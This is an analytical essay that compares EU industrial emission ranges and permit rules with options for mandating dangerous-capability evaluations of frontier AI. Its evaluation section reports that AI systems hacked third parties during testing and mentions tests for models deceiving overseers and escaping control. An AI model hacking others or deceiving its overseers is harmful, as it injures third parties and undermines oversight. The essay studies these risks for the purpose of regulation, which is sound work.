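# Performance Levels or Prescribed Methods: EU Emission Ranges as a Model for AI Evaluation Mandates

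## Rules that set results, rules that set methods, and rules that set management

Binding safety and environmental rules can set a result and let the firm choose how to achieve it, prescribe a method, or require the firm to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and follow that plan. European Union law on industrial pollution uses all three types of rule, with numerical emission ranges at its centre. Legislators who want the developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to test their models for dangerous capabilities now face the same choice.

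A result rule, also called a performance standard, fixes an outcome. For example, a building code may require that all occupants be able to leave within a set number of minutes. The architect may comply with wider stairs, more doors or fewer floors. A method rule, or prescriptive or design standard, fixes what the firm must do or use. An employer who has to put up a hazard sign in a particular colour scheme complies by putting up the sign, whether or not anybody reads it. Both examples follow the US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018), a chapter in a study of how governments regulate high-hazard industries.

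Management rules are less familiar. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes them as rules that require firms to do their own planning and make their own internal rules, without specifying the technology or the output. Food safety is the usual example. The rule requires a food processor to identify the risks in its operations and draw up a plan to reduce them, without having to set any cooking temperatures itself. The regulator checks the analysis and the plan against criteria in the rule.

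*Rule Design* (Coglianese, 2024) arranges these rules in a grid with two axes. One runs from means to ends, and the other from "micro" rules, which target one specific contributor to a problem, to "macro" rules, which direct the firm's attention to the ultimate problem. Method rules are micro means, and management rules are macro means. Result rules are micro ends, and Coglianese's example is a limit on air pollution from a factory. The fourth type, macro ends, is the general duty clause, which requires a firm to avoid accidents and penalizes it if one happens. Regulators mostly keep this clause as a backstop.

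The grid helps distinguish management rules from performance-based ones. A management rule makes planning compulsory, as the National Academies point out, and the firm cannot substitute some other activity for it. A company with no written plan has broken the rule even if its safety record is spotless. Some regulators still call management rules "performance-based" because the firm remains free to choose its equipment and routines.

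Few regulations are purely of one type. A single regulation may require an employer to provide protective equipment (a method) that has passed approved tests for fire and impact resistance (a result). The Mercatus Center, an American research centre, follows earlier work by Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead in treating performance and design standards as two ends of a spectrum, on which regulators choose a point according to how much discretion they want to leave. The law governing a single industry can also contain hundreds of separate commands. It is therefore better to classify a law duty by duty than to ask whether the whole law is result-based.

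### Permits and BAT conclusions in the Industrial Emissions Directive

The European Union's *Directive 2010/75/EU* (2010), usually known as the Industrial Emissions Directive, is the main EU law on pollution from large industrial sites. Like any directive, it binds the Member States, which then write it into national law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, estimated that the Directive covered around 52,000 large installations and livestock farms when it proposed a revision in 2022. EU Monitor's list of sectors from the proposal includes power plants, refineries, waste incineration, cement, glass, chemicals, paper, and the intensive rearing of pigs and poultry. The revision became law in 2024 and, according to a European Parliament summary, added mining and large-scale battery manufacturing.

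Nobody may run such an installation without a permit, which is a written authorisation to operate. The operator is the person or company that runs or controls the installation, and the competent authority is the public body that grants the permit and sets its conditions. Those conditions include emission limit values, which are amounts or concentrations of particular pollutants that the installation may not exceed over a stated period.

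The authority must set these numbers by reference to BAT conclusions, a legally adopted document for each sector that lists the best available techniques (BAT) and the emission levels associated with them. The European Union's directive defines each word of the phrase. "Techniques" covers the technology and the way people design, build, maintain, operate and close down the plant. "Available" techniques are those developed on a scale that lets the sector adopt them under economically and technically viable conditions, given their costs and advantages. The "best" techniques are the most effective in protecting the environment as a whole, including human health and the climate.

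The emission level associated with the best available techniques, or BAT-AEL, is the range of emissions that plants obtain in normal operation using one or more of those techniques. It is expressed as an average over a given period and under specified reference conditions, which are the fixed conditions to which technicians convert each measurement. The same chimney can give a high reading over half an hour and a low average over a year, and mixing clean air into the gas lowers the concentration. A number therefore cannot serve as a limit unless its averaging period and reference conditions are specified.

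The Commission is responsible for the conclusions. It organises an exchange of information, including performance data from installations, among Member States, the industries concerned, non-governmental organisations and the European Chemicals Agency. The exchange may take up to four years and leads to a long BAT reference document for the sector. A forum of governments, industry and non-governmental organisations gives an opinion on the draft. The Commission then adopts the conclusions, which are the part with legal force, through a procedure in which Member State representatives vote.

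All the kinds of rule appear in this law. The core is a result rule, under which the competent authority must set limits which ensure that emissions in normal operation do not exceed the BAT-AELs, "without prescribing the use of any technique or specific technology". Operators are not free to choose how they measure emissions, however, because method rules require the permit to specify the measurement methodology, how often measurements take place and how to evaluate them. Since the 2024 revision, a management rule has also required each operator to prepare and implement an environmental management system, with objectives, performance indicators and an inventory of hazardous substances, which an outside auditor must examine at least every three years. The law also imposes a general duty that an installation cause "no significant pollution".

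The management rule is the least settled of the three. A pending amendment, summarised in the European Parliament's *Simplification of some requirements and reduction of administrative burden*, would abolish the audit and the inventory and move the deadline for having a management system from 2027 to 2030. The Council, which represents the national governments, accepted a 2030 deadline in its negotiating position but kept the inventory, as ESG Post's *EU Council backs regulatory shake-up to slash environmental red tape* reported. Parliament and Council were still negotiating in mid-October 2026, according to the legislative tracker BILL (2026). The amendment would keep the central arrangement of a numerical range with a free choice of technique.

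### Frontier models and dangerous-capability evaluations

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced systems in existence. The threshold therefore rises as the technology advances. A general-purpose model can write software, answer a chemistry question and plan a holiday. No specification drawn up in advance lists everything it can do, so developers find out by testing.

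A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do something that would raise the risk of severe harm. In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes the usual subjects: help with making and delivering chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; the automation of sophisticated cyberattacks; and autonomous action, above all the ability to carry out AI research without people. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive its overseers and escape their control.

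In the least demanding kind of biology test, for example, the developer compares a new model's scores on sets of biology questions with those of an older model already judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower, the developer may stop there. If it does not, experts can identify a bottleneck, a skill whose absence they believe keeps most would-be attackers from succeeding, and test for that. They might, for instance, test laboratory technique by checking whether the model can guide a novice through a practical protocol. The most demanding kind of test simulates a large part of the attack. Novices work through a harmless stand-in for the core steps, some with the model and some without, and the evaluators measure how much access to the model raises the success rate. The Forum's report presents this sequence as a conceptual outline, and developers often run the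 tests in parallel or in another order.

A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did too little to elicit it. Elicitation means giving the model tools, trying different prompts, allowing repeated attempts, and sometimes training it further. A model may also refuse a question it could have answered, so evaluators have to distinguish refusal from inability.

Developers do most of this testing themselves, before release and at points during development, though a benchmark run on a half-trained model may reveal little. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with third-party evaluators, amid doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced American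 models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework a month later.

Testing an AI system can itself cause harm. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, recounts disclosures from the summer of 2026 that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked third parties during testing. Taylor, who set up the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs an AI company, uses these disclosures to argue for public, standardised testing tools. They also show a practical difference from pollution control, where sampling a chimney's emissions does not add to them.

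Several developers have published safety frameworks that tie these tests to decisions. The frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training create and deploy a weapon of mass destruction. Safeguards include refusals, filters, limits on access and security against theft of the model. A plant that exceeds its emission limit value breaches its permit, but a developer whose model crosses a capability threshold does not breach its framework if it adds the safeguards or, under some frameworks, shows in a second assessment that the remaining risk is acceptable. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards even though the models had not clearly crossed a threshold, because tests could not rule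 out that they would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### What an evaluation mandate could fix

An evaluation mandate turns such testing into a legal duty. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them. A legislature must decide how much more to specify. It could specify how to test, by naming the tasks, the tools the model receives and the number of attempts. It could specify what the test must show. Or it could require only that the developer write down a reasoned procedure for evaluating its models, follow it and be ready to defend it.

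Schuett and colleagues ask a related question about how specific a requirement should be. Their scale runs from a principle, such as that frontier systems "should be safe and secure", to a rule that developers must evaluate their models by a set protocol. Any of the three kinds of rule can be general or specific. "Safe and secure" is a very general result, but a legislature could also write a result in exact figures or a method in vague words ("use appropriate tests").

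Evaluation is itself a form of measurement, which complicates the comparison with emissions law. Under the Industrial Emissions Directive, authorities require monitoring so that they can tell whether a plant has kept within its emission limit. A legislature could require evaluations from AI developers without setting any limit. Somebody who proposes to regulate AI evaluations "by results", on the model of emissions law, might therefore mean either of two things.

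The first is the danger level of the model. The law would limit how much dangerous capability a model may have, or how much may remain once its safeguards are in place, and the evaluation would show whether the model is within that limit. This is the counterpart of the emission limit value. The second is the quality of the evaluation. The law would state how good the test must be, for example how small an effect it must be able to detect, and would leave the developer to design it. A developer whose test met that standard would comply however dangerous the model turned out to be.

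Emissions law sets results and methods in separate provisions. Article 15 of the European Union's directive deals with the level of pollution. Article 16 requires monitoring laboratories to follow European standards for quality control or, where none exist, other standards that ensure data of equivalent scientific quality. Article 15a limits any correction to a reading to the measurement uncertainty of the method. The Frontier Model Forum makes much the same distinction between capability thresholds, which concern the model, and validity, which is whether a test accurately measures the intended capability.

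Suppose a law uses the simulated attack with novices. A rule about danger might forbid the release of any model that raises the novices' success rate by more than ten percentage points. A rule about quality might require a study with at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point rise if there is one. Both rules use the same figure, but they impose very different duties. If a fifth of the novices succeed without the model, a study would need roughly 290 people in each group to meet the second rule, at the customary 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Under the first rule alone, a developer could recruit 20 people for each group, where ten points amounts to two people, and report that it had found no significant effect.

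## How an emission range is derived from plant data

An emission range begins with questionnaires that plant operators fill in. For each industrial sector, the Commission sets up a technical working group of experts from national governments, companies, environmental organisations and the Commission. The European Bureau for Research on Industrial Transformation and Emissions (EU BRITE) in Seville, long known as the European IPPC Bureau, runs the work. The group collects data from working plants, decides which techniques are the best available, and then works out the emission levels those techniques achieve. The group follows the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 10 February 2012* (Decision 2012/119/EU). A legislator who wants a comparable number for an AI model would need some counterpart to each of these steps.

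### Which plants supply the data

The group agrees at its opening meeting on a questionnaire template and on what counts as normal operation in the sector. Members then have about six months to send in most of the data. The figures have to come from single plants and recent years, because an average over several plants usually cannot show which technique produced which result. The guidance also recommends grading data from A, for estimates based on a large amount of fully representative information, to E, for engineering judgement based only on assumptions. Grades A and B are the most suitable for deciding what is best.

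The plants are not a random sample. The group looks for the best performers in particular, with enough detail to explain how they do so well, and it also gathers data on the rest of the sector so that the reference document can describe current emissions. Members must discuss how to keep the data representative, but the guidance sets no minimum number of plants. A technique can even qualify as best on the evidence of one installation anywhere in the world, provided the group examines thoroughly whether the rest of the sector could use it. The European Environmental Bureau (2024), a federation of environmental groups, objects in *Proposals for an EU BREF Process fit for the 2050 goals* that most data still come from plants inside the EU and depend on the goodwill of operators. (BREF is the usual abbreviation for a BAT reference document.)

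The group can make little use of an emission figure without its context, so operators also report their fuel and raw materials, their products, the plant's operating load, the year of construction and of any major refit, the techniques in use, and the conditions under which exhaust gas bypassed the cleaning equipment. For each measurement, they give the method and standard, the frequency, the averaging period, the detection limit, the uncertainty, and who collected the data. The European Commission recommends hourly or daily averages covering a year or more, because a yearly average smooths out the peaks. The Bureau can calculate longer averages from a long series of short ones, but it cannot recover the short averages from a yearly figure.

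### The parts of a level

Each element of the definition of a BAT-AEL, in Article 3(13) of the Industrial Emissions Directive, affects the number.

*Normal operating conditions* exclude start-up and shutdown, leaks, malfunctions, momentary stoppages and the final closure of the plant. Including these periods would raise the range, because a boiler starting from cold burns its fuel badly and its cleaning equipment may not yet be warm enough to work. Operators still have duties during these periods. For example, the conclusions for large combustion plants call for a management plan and for monitoring emissions during abnormal operation.

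The phrase *using a best available technique or a combination of them* ties the level to particular techniques. A plant that uses none of them may appear in the reference document's survey of current emissions, but its results do not belong in the range.

*An average over a given period* can mean several things. In the conclusions for large combustion plants, a daily average is the mean of the valid hourly averages from a continuously running instrument over 24 hours, and a yearly average is their mean over a year. An hourly average is valid if the instrument was neither faulty nor under maintenance. Where technicians measure only periodically, they usually average three consecutive measurements of at least 30 minutes each.

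*Specified reference conditions* define the state of the gas for which a concentration is stated. For combustion plants, this is dry gas at 0°C and normal atmospheric pressure, with a set oxygen content that depends on the fuel and type of plant. The usual unit is milligrams per normal cubic metre (mg/Nm³), where "normal" refers to the volume the gas would occupy under those conditions.

The group also has to decide whether to express each level as a concentration or as a load, such as kilograms of pollutant per tonne of product. Most levels are concentrations. The choice can reverse the ranking of two plants, because a plant that recycles its water discharges less water, so the same amount of pollutant is more concentrated. During the review for the textile industry, the draft range for chemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution in water, was 40–120 mg per litre. A footnote raised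 the upper end to 150 mg per litre for plants that discharged less than 25 cubic metres of waste water per tonne of textiles, according to slides from the European IPPC Bureau's *TXT BREF review* (2020).

### Setting the lower and upper ends

The working group attaches a level to a technique only "where there is a sound basis for doing so", which depends on how many plants sent data and how good the data are. Many conclusions therefore have no number. The one on noise from combustion plants lists only techniques, such as quiet equipment, barriers and better maintenance. The Commission does give figures for carbon monoxide from coal plants, but "as an indication" and not as BAT-AELs. The condition will be harder to meet in new sectors, because the group can only use results from plants that already exist. In June 2026, EU BRITE held the opening meeting for a first reference document on battery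 gigafactories, which it describes as an emerging sector (EU BRITE, 2026).

The level is expressed as a range where there is a sound basis for one. Plants that use the best techniques still differ in design, size, capacity and product purity, so their emissions also differ. The European Commission prefers a range with a lower and an upper value to an expression such as "below 10", which gives less information. A form such as "< 3–10" is acceptable when the cleanest plants emit so little that instruments can hardly detect it.

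The group sets the lower end of the range at the level that one or more plants achieved in normal operation with the best-performing technique. It may leave that result out, but the reference document must then explain why. One reason the guidance specifically mentions is that the plant with the lowest emissions of one pollutant may do worse on another.

The guidance is much looser for the upper end. The group derives it "by considering the range of performance associated with the application of the BAT" in normal operation. The text gives no percentile or formula and does not specify whether to look at a plant's typical year or its worst. South Korea, by contrast, has a set procedure for each end, and the OECD's *Guidance Document on Determining BAT, BAT-Associated Environmental Performance Levels* (2020) presents both as examples for other countries.

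The group may also round the values to allow for gaps in the data, measurement uncertainty and differences between monitoring methods. This partly explains why the published tables contain so many multiples of five.

Members try to reach consensus at a final meeting. The meeting on surface treatment of metals and plastics in autumn 2026 lasted five days and had 92 participants. Consensus is not required, and if a member disagrees and supports the objection in time with technical, environmental or economic data, the reference document records the objection and who made it. A range therefore depends partly on measurements and partly on negotiation among members who have seen the same data. In the textile review, 15 of the 61 comments on the draft table of water emissions concerned chemical oxygen demand or its footnote, including some requests to lower the upper end of the range.

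### Nitrogen oxides from coal

*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/1442* contains the BAT conclusions for large combustion plants, which the EU reissued in 2021 as Decision 2021/2326. Conclusion 20 lists five options, used alone or together, for reducing nitrogen oxides (NOx) from coal and lignite (soft brown coal): better control of combustion; burners and air flows designed to form less NOx; selective catalytic reduction (SCR); selective non-catalytic reduction (SNCR); and systems that remove nitrogen and sulphur oxides together. SCR and SNCR both destroy NOx with ammonia or a similar reagent. SCR passes the gas and the reagent over a catalyst, while SNCR injects the reagent into the hot boiler without one.

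The ranges below are in mg/Nm³. Plant size means thermal input, the heat content of the fuel a plant can burn, in megawatts (MW).

| Plant | New, yearly average | Existing, yearly average | New, daily average | Existing, daily average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 MW | 100–150 | 100–270 | 155–200 | 165–330 |
| 100 to under 300 MW | 50–100 | 100–180 | 80–130 | 155–210 |
| 300 MW or more, fluidised bed or pulverised lignite | 50–85 | < 85–150 | 80–125 | 140–165 |
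| 300 MW or more, pulverised coal | 65–85 | 65–150 | 80–125 | < 85–165 |

The existing plants in the last row are boilers that burn coal ground to powder, have a thermal input of at least 300 MW and received their permits before the conclusions appeared in 2017. NOx means nitrogen monoxide and nitrogen dioxide together, expressed as if all of it were nitrogen dioxide. With the best available techniques, such a boiler emits 65–150 mg of NOx per normal cubic metre of dry gas at 6 per cent oxygen, averaged over the valid hours of a year. The daily range is higher, at < 85–165 mg, and both ranges apply at once.

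The footnotes change some of these numbers. The yearly range does not apply to existing plants that run for fewer than 1,500 hours a year. For a boiler that was already operating on 7 January 2014 and runs for more than 1,500 hours a year, the upper end of the daily range is 200 instead of 165. The upper end is 340 for some boilers dating from before July 1987 that run for fewer than 1,500 hours a year and can use neither SCR nor SNCR. The working group has dealt with much of the variety among old plants in such footnotes rather than in the main table.

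Size matters because it affects which techniques a plant can use. SCR is "not generally applicable" below 100 MW, and existing plants of that size have an upper end of 270. Age matters because an owner has to fit new equipment around an old boiler. In the last row, new and existing plants share a lower end of 65 but have upper ends of 85 and 150. The last two rows differ by fuel and boiler type, and a footnote raises the yearly upper end for existing lignite boilers to 175. Larger plants do not always have lower numbers. A new plant of 200 MW has a lower end of 50, compared with 65 for a much larger new boiler burning pulverised coal.

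The ammonia range in conclusion 7 has a different structure because its two ends mostly reflect two different techniques, both of which count as best, rather than chance differences between plants with the same equipment. SCR and SNCR remove NOx but leave some unused ammonia in the gas. An operator who injects more reagent to reduce NOx will tend to release more ammonia, so the conclusion recommends optimising the ratio of reagent to NOx. The range is < 3–10 mg/Nm³, as a yearly average or an average over the sampling period. Plants can achieve the lower end with SCR, while the upper end corresponds to SNCR without wet gas cleaning. For biomass plants with a variable load, and for engines burning heavy fuel oil or gas oil, the upper end is 15 mg/Nm³.

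### The dispute over where the ends belong

Because the guidance contains so little about how to set the upper end, industry has proposed a rule. In October 2015 a group of regulated sectors published a *Systematic approach for deriving suitable BAT-AEL ranges*, available on the website of the metals association Eurometaux. The upper end would be the maximum emission observed at any plant using the best techniques. The lower end would lie above the lowest of these plants' maximum values, so even the cleanest plant would be represented by its worst result. Before setting either end, the group would exclude performance that a plant achieved only in special circumstances, such as having to meet a strict local air quality standard.

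A permit limit derived from the range is a ceiling that the plant must respect in every averaging period. The sectors therefore argued that if the group set the upper end at plants' average emissions, a plant with the best techniques in good working order would break its limit whenever its raw material, product or load was unfavourable. In May 2017 they presented a revised *systematic approach for deriving suitable BAT-AELs ranges*. The first paper had required techniques to be "generally applicable" only for the lower end of the range, and the revision applied this condition to the upper end too. It also asked the group to exclude results from techniques with limited use in the EU.

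Suppose three plants with the best techniques report yearly averages for three years: 60, 66 and 72 at the first plant, 90, 100 and 115 at the second, and 120, 130 and 160 at the third. Under the Commission's guidance, the lower end of the range could be 60. Under the industry method, it would be about 72, and the upper end would be 160, the worst year of the worst plant. A working group that doubted whether the third plant was a good example of the best techniques could set the upper end at 115. All four figures come from honestly reported data, and the choice between 115 and 160 matters more to the operators than any refinement of the measurements.

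The industry argument is sound for ordinary variation, but adding plants and years of data can raise a maximum and never lower it. The sectors' other request, for data from as many plants as possible over a long period, would therefore tend to raise the upper end of the range. Allowing for most of the special circumstances they list would also remove unusually low results and leave the high ones in.

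In its 2024 paper, the European Environmental Bureau takes the opposite position to these proposals on almost every point, though it did not write the paper as a reply to them. It would collect data only from the most effective plants, which would already have to comply with the existing conclusions plus an "improvement factor" of perhaps 15 to 25 per cent. It cites the American approach to hazardous air pollutants, under which the minimum standard for a group of more than 30 existing plants can be no weaker than the average of the best-performing 12 per cent. The Bureau would also keep arguments about cost out of the working group's discussions and end wide ranges, which it defines as those with an upper end three or more times the lower. It would put plants with high emissions for very specific technical reasons in a footnote.

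By that test the NOx range of 65–150 is acceptable, since its upper end is 2.3 times its lower end. The sulphur dioxide range for the same boilers is 10–130, a ratio of 13. Plants can reach the lower end by combining low-sulphur fuel with the most advanced wet cleaning systems. With a range that wide, the permit writer has little guidance on what a given plant ought to achieve and a great deal to decide.

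### What a range leaves out

The range records what good plants achieve at a cost the sector can bear. The working group does not calculate how much nitrogen oxide (NOx) people can safely breathe. In the coal table, the upper end for large boilers is 150 for old ones and 85 for new ones, although a milligram of NOx does the same damage from either. The upper end is higher for old boilers because old plants are difficult to refit.

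EU law deals with harm mainly through environmental quality standards, which limit the concentration of a pollutant in the surrounding air or water. Where those standards require it, an authority can impose stricter conditions than the best available techniques would achieve. A plant within its range may still pollute too much for a valley with several other factories, while the same emissions may do little harm on a windy coast. The European Environmental Bureau would like to join the two systems by aiming the ranges at the World Health Organization's air quality guidelines, which would change the basis of the numbers as well as their strictness. The 2024 revision of the directive added human health to the definition of "best", but only as a reason for preferring one technique over another, and the emission levels are still derived from the performance of plants.

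A range also reflects past plant performance, because by the Bureau's count an average of 12.2 years passes between the date of the plant data and the date on which operators have to apply the conclusions. Under the guidance, most reviews were expected to take two to three years. Much of the delay therefore comes from the age of the data when drafting starts and the time operators have to adapt after it ends.

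### The 2026 amendment

The Commission has revised the guidance to match the 2024 directive, and the committee of Member State representatives gave a favourable opinion on the draft on 13 July 2026 (EU BRITE, 2026). Europalov's *Industriutslippsdirektivet (IED)* (2026), a Norwegian summary based on a ministry note, lists the changes. Working groups will be able to revise part of a reference document without reopening all of it. They will have at most four years to draft a document, and versions may be no more than eight years apart. They will also have to cover resource efficiency, hazardous substances, greenhouse gases and biodiversity, and set performance levels for more than emissions. The EU's chemicals and environment agencies gain a role, as does a new innovation centre that tracks emerging techniques. Stronger rules will protect confidential business information. The summary mentions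 no new method for setting the two ends of a range.

On 8 October 2026, the Commission adopted operating rules for large pig and poultry farms, another measure from the same committee meeting (The Brussels Times, *EU cracks down on farm emissions, targeting major livestock producers by 2032*, 2026). Europalov's entry of 2 October still listed the amended guidance as a draft, and EU BRITE's news page had no notice of its publication by late November.

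## How the range becomes a binding limit while the technique stays free

A published emission range binds a power station indirectly, through the public authority that writes the station's permit. The authority is bound by the range, and the operator must then comply with the limit in the permit. The European Union's directive sets out the steps from the range to that limit.

Under Article 14, a permit must contain an emission limit value for each pollutant the plant is likely to emit in significant quantities. Once the Commission publishes conclusions on a plant's main activity, the authority has four years to reconsider the permit, update it if necessary and ensure that the plant complies. The limit applies where emissions leave the plant. The authority disregards any dilution before that point, so an operator cannot comply by mixing in clean air.

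Article 15(2) forbids the authority to prescribe a technique when it sets limits, and the same ban applies to general binding rules, which a Member State may adopt for a whole category of plants. Article 11 requires operators to apply the best available techniques. This is compatible with the ban because operators must reach the standard of the best techniques but may choose among them. In its conclusions on combustion plants, the European Commission calls its lists of techniques "neither prescriptive nor exhaustive" and accepts any other technique that gives at least equivalent protection.

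Operators must disclose the technique they choose. A permit application must describe the proposed technology and outline the main alternatives the applicant studied. The operator must also inform the authority before making any change that may affect the environment, and a substantial change needs its own permit. The authority therefore knows which equipment the operator is relying on to meet the limit, but it cannot dictate that choice.

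### One boiler and three ways to reduce nitrogen oxides

For a pulverised-coal boiler with a thermal input of 600 MW that started up in 1998 and runs for 5,000 hours a year, the BAT-AEL for nitrogen oxides (NOx) is 65–150 mg/Nm³ as a yearly average. If better burners and air flows brought such a boiler's yearly average down to 240 mg/Nm³, adding selective non-catalytic reduction (SNCR) would cut that by 40 per cent to 144. Adding selective catalytic reduction (SCR) instead would cut it by 70 per cent to 72. These performance figures are invented, and real boilers differ widely.

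With these figures, combustion changes alone would not be enough, since 240 is far above the range. A better-designed boiler might meet the range with those changes alone, and its operator would then need neither SNCR nor SCR.

SNCR would bring the boiler within the range, but only 6 mg below the upper end, so a year of unfavourable coal could put the plant in breach. It may also be unsuitable for a boiler with a very large cross-section, where the reagent does not mix evenly with the gas. SCR would leave a much wider margin. Conclusion 20 mentions technical and economic obstacles to fitting SCR to existing plants, but only those that run for fewer than 1,500 hours a year, so this operator cannot rely on that provision.

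The law lets the operator choose the technique but regulates that technique's side effects. An operator who uses either SNCR or SCR must also keep ammonia emissions within their own range and measure them continuously. A plant with SCR must also measure sulphur trioxide once a year, but it may reduce its ammonia measurements to one a year if those emissions prove stable enough. An operator who relied on combustion changes alone would have none of these duties.

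### Techniques that are not on the list

If the operator prefers a process that the conclusions do not describe, Article 14(5) requires the authority to determine that the process is a best available technique, giving special consideration to general criteria in an annex to the directive. The authority must also apply the usual rules on emission limits. For NOx, the new process must keep the boiler's emissions below a set limit, which is easy to check with an instrument in the chimney.

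Where the conclusions contain no emission level, the authority must ensure that the unlisted technique protects the environment as well as the listed ones do. They contain none for noise, for example, so an authority assessing a new way to quieten a coal conveyor would have to estimate how much a barrier or an enclosure would have reduced the noise at that site, then compare the new method with that estimate. For activities that no conclusions cover, the authority must determine the best available techniques itself, after consulting the operator.

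Freedom of technique is easier to administer when the law sets a numerical level. An AI law that let developers replace a listed evaluation with one of their own would lack such a level, so it would be harder to administer unless it also specified what an adequate evaluation must be able to detect.

### From "do not exceed" to "strictest achievable"

The 2024 revision changed how the authority picks a number from the range. The original text of Article 15, still available on the British government's legislation website, required limits that would keep emissions in normal operation from exceeding the BAT-AELs. For the boiler, any yearly limit up to 150 met that requirement, so the lower end of the range, 65, had no legal effect.

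IMPEL, the network of European environmental regulators, found that authorities generally set limits at the upper end of the range. The old wording gave them little reason to do otherwise. An authority could defend a limit of 150 by pointing to the published table, but would have needed evidence about the individual plant to defend a limit of 90. Because the upper end became the limit in most permits, industry and environmental groups argued hard about where it should lie.

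The revised Article 15(3) requires the authority to set the "strictest achievable" limit by applying BAT in the installation, considering the entire range. The operator must first assess that range, analyse whether the plant could feasibly meet its strictest end, and demonstrate the best overall performance the plant can achieve. The assessment must account for cross-media effects, where a technique reduces one kind of pollution but adds to another. Member States that use general binding rules must carry out a similar analysis for each category of similar plants. The European Parliament's *Pollution*, a press release on the political agreement of November 2023, listed this change first and also mentioned penalties of at least 3 per cent of annual EU turnover for operators that do not comply.

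For the boiler, the change could decide which equipment the operator buys. SNCR at 144 was lawful under the old wording, but the operator's assessment now has to address the fact that SCR would bring the boiler down to 72. If SCR is feasible, the authority might set the limit at 80, and SNCR would no longer be enough. The permit still would not mention SCR, and the operator could use any other process that kept emissions below 80, but of the three options it was considering, only SCR would do so.

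An operator might reply that SNCR is also a best available technique, so 144 is the strictest limit achievable by applying BAT. The wording counts against this argument, since the assessment must demonstrate the best performance that "the installation can achieve", which suggests the potential of the plant and not of the equipment its owner prefers. The argument still has some basis, because Article 15(3) does not define feasibility or specify whether the cost to a single plant counts. The law does consider cost elsewhere, in the definition of "available" techniques for the whole sector and in the derogation for individual plants. An operator could also argue that the reagent and the spent catalyst make SCR worse overall.

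The new procedure also depends on evidence from the operator, who has the most to gain from a lax limit. The authority makes the decision, but the operator writes the assessment and knows the boiler better than any official. The authority can check the assessment against the reference document and the results of similar plants, but this is harder when the operator says that something about this particular boiler makes the lower end of the range unattainable.

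Authorities may express a limit in values, periods or reference conditions that differ from those of the range, for example as kilograms of NOx per hour. They must then check the monitoring results at least once a year to ensure that emissions have not exceeded the BAT-AELs. The revision kept this option.

The new rule will not apply to most existing plants for some time. National governments restated the revision's transitional provisions in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), their negotiating text on the simplification proposal. Under that text, the new Article 15(3) applies to a plant already covered by the directive when the authority updates its permit in response to BAT conclusions published after 1 July 2026. It can apply sooner if the authority has to reopen the permit for another reason, such as an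 air quality standard, and it applies to all such plants by 1 September 2036. The current conclusions for combustion plants, the European Commission's *Establishing best available techniques (BAT) conclusions* (2021), predate the July 2026 cutoff, so they do not trigger the change. The boiler's limit may therefore stay at 150 for years, and probably few authorities have yet had to decide what "achievable" means for an old plant.

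### Limits above and below the range

An authority may set a limit above the BAT-AEL if an assessment shows that the cost of meeting the level would be disproportionate to the environmental benefits. The disproportion must result from the plant's location, its local environmental conditions or its technical characteristics. Under Article 15(5), the authority must publish its reasons with the permit conditions and reassess the derogation at least every four years. The limit may not exceed the fixed maximum values in the directive's annexes, where these apply. A separate derogation covers crises such as a severe energy shortage, and lasts three months, extendable once by three more. The original Article 15 also allowed temporary derogations of up to nine months for testing emerging techniques, since a new process may exceed the limit while engineers are still adjusting it.

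Under Article 18, by contrast, if an environmental quality standard for the surrounding air or water requires stricter conditions than the best available techniques can achieve, the permit must include additional measures to reduce the plant's contribution to pollution in the area. Suppose the boiler stands in a valley where traffic and several factories have pushed NOx levels above the standard. The authority might set a limit of 50, below the lower end of the range, or restrict the boiler's operating hours, and the operator would have to comply even if no better equipment existed.

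The authority must then assess how the stricter conditions affect the concentration of the pollutant in the valley. If the plant's emissions have a measurable effect there, the Member State must ensure that the air is monitored as well as the chimney. The authority cannot grant a derogation under Article 15(5) that could put compliance with a quality standard at risk. Article 14(4) also allows an authority to set stricter conditions than BAT can achieve, even where no quality standard requires them.

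A plant must meet both its BAT-based limits and any stricter conditions under Article 18. Setting those conditions requires an agreed environmental quality standard and a way to trace a share of the pollution to one plant, and the emission range provides neither.

### Where the law does name a technique or a plan

Operators sometimes have less freedom than Article 15(2) suggests. Conclusion 18, on the general environmental performance of coal plants, lists only one technique, an integrated combustion process that makes the boiler efficient and includes basic measures against NOx, such as staged air or low-NOx burners. The conclusion sets no emission level, and the European Commission describes the technique as generally applicable. An operator could still propose an equivalent technique, but would have no number to prove that it was equivalent. In practice, operators can expect to need combustion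 measures whichever further NOx technique they use.

Conclusion 8 requires the operator to use emission control systems at "optimal capacity and availability". An operator with SCR and a limit of 150 might save money by injecting less reagent and letting emissions rise from 72 towards the limit. The limit alone would allow this, but conclusion 8 gives the authority grounds to object. But "optimal" is vague, and the operator could argue that using less reagent also releases less ammonia.

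Article 14(2) allows the authority to supplement or replace an emission limit value with an equivalent parameter or a technical measure, provided the level of protection is equivalent. This is useful where there is no chimney to measure in. For dust blown off an open coal heap, a permit may more sensibly require the operator to enclose or wet the heap than set a concentration limit. Article 15(2)'s ban on prescribing a specific technology also applies to these measures, which is in tension with the idea of a technical measure. One solution is for the permit to specify the function, such as keeping stored coal enclosed, and leave the design of the enclosure to the operator.

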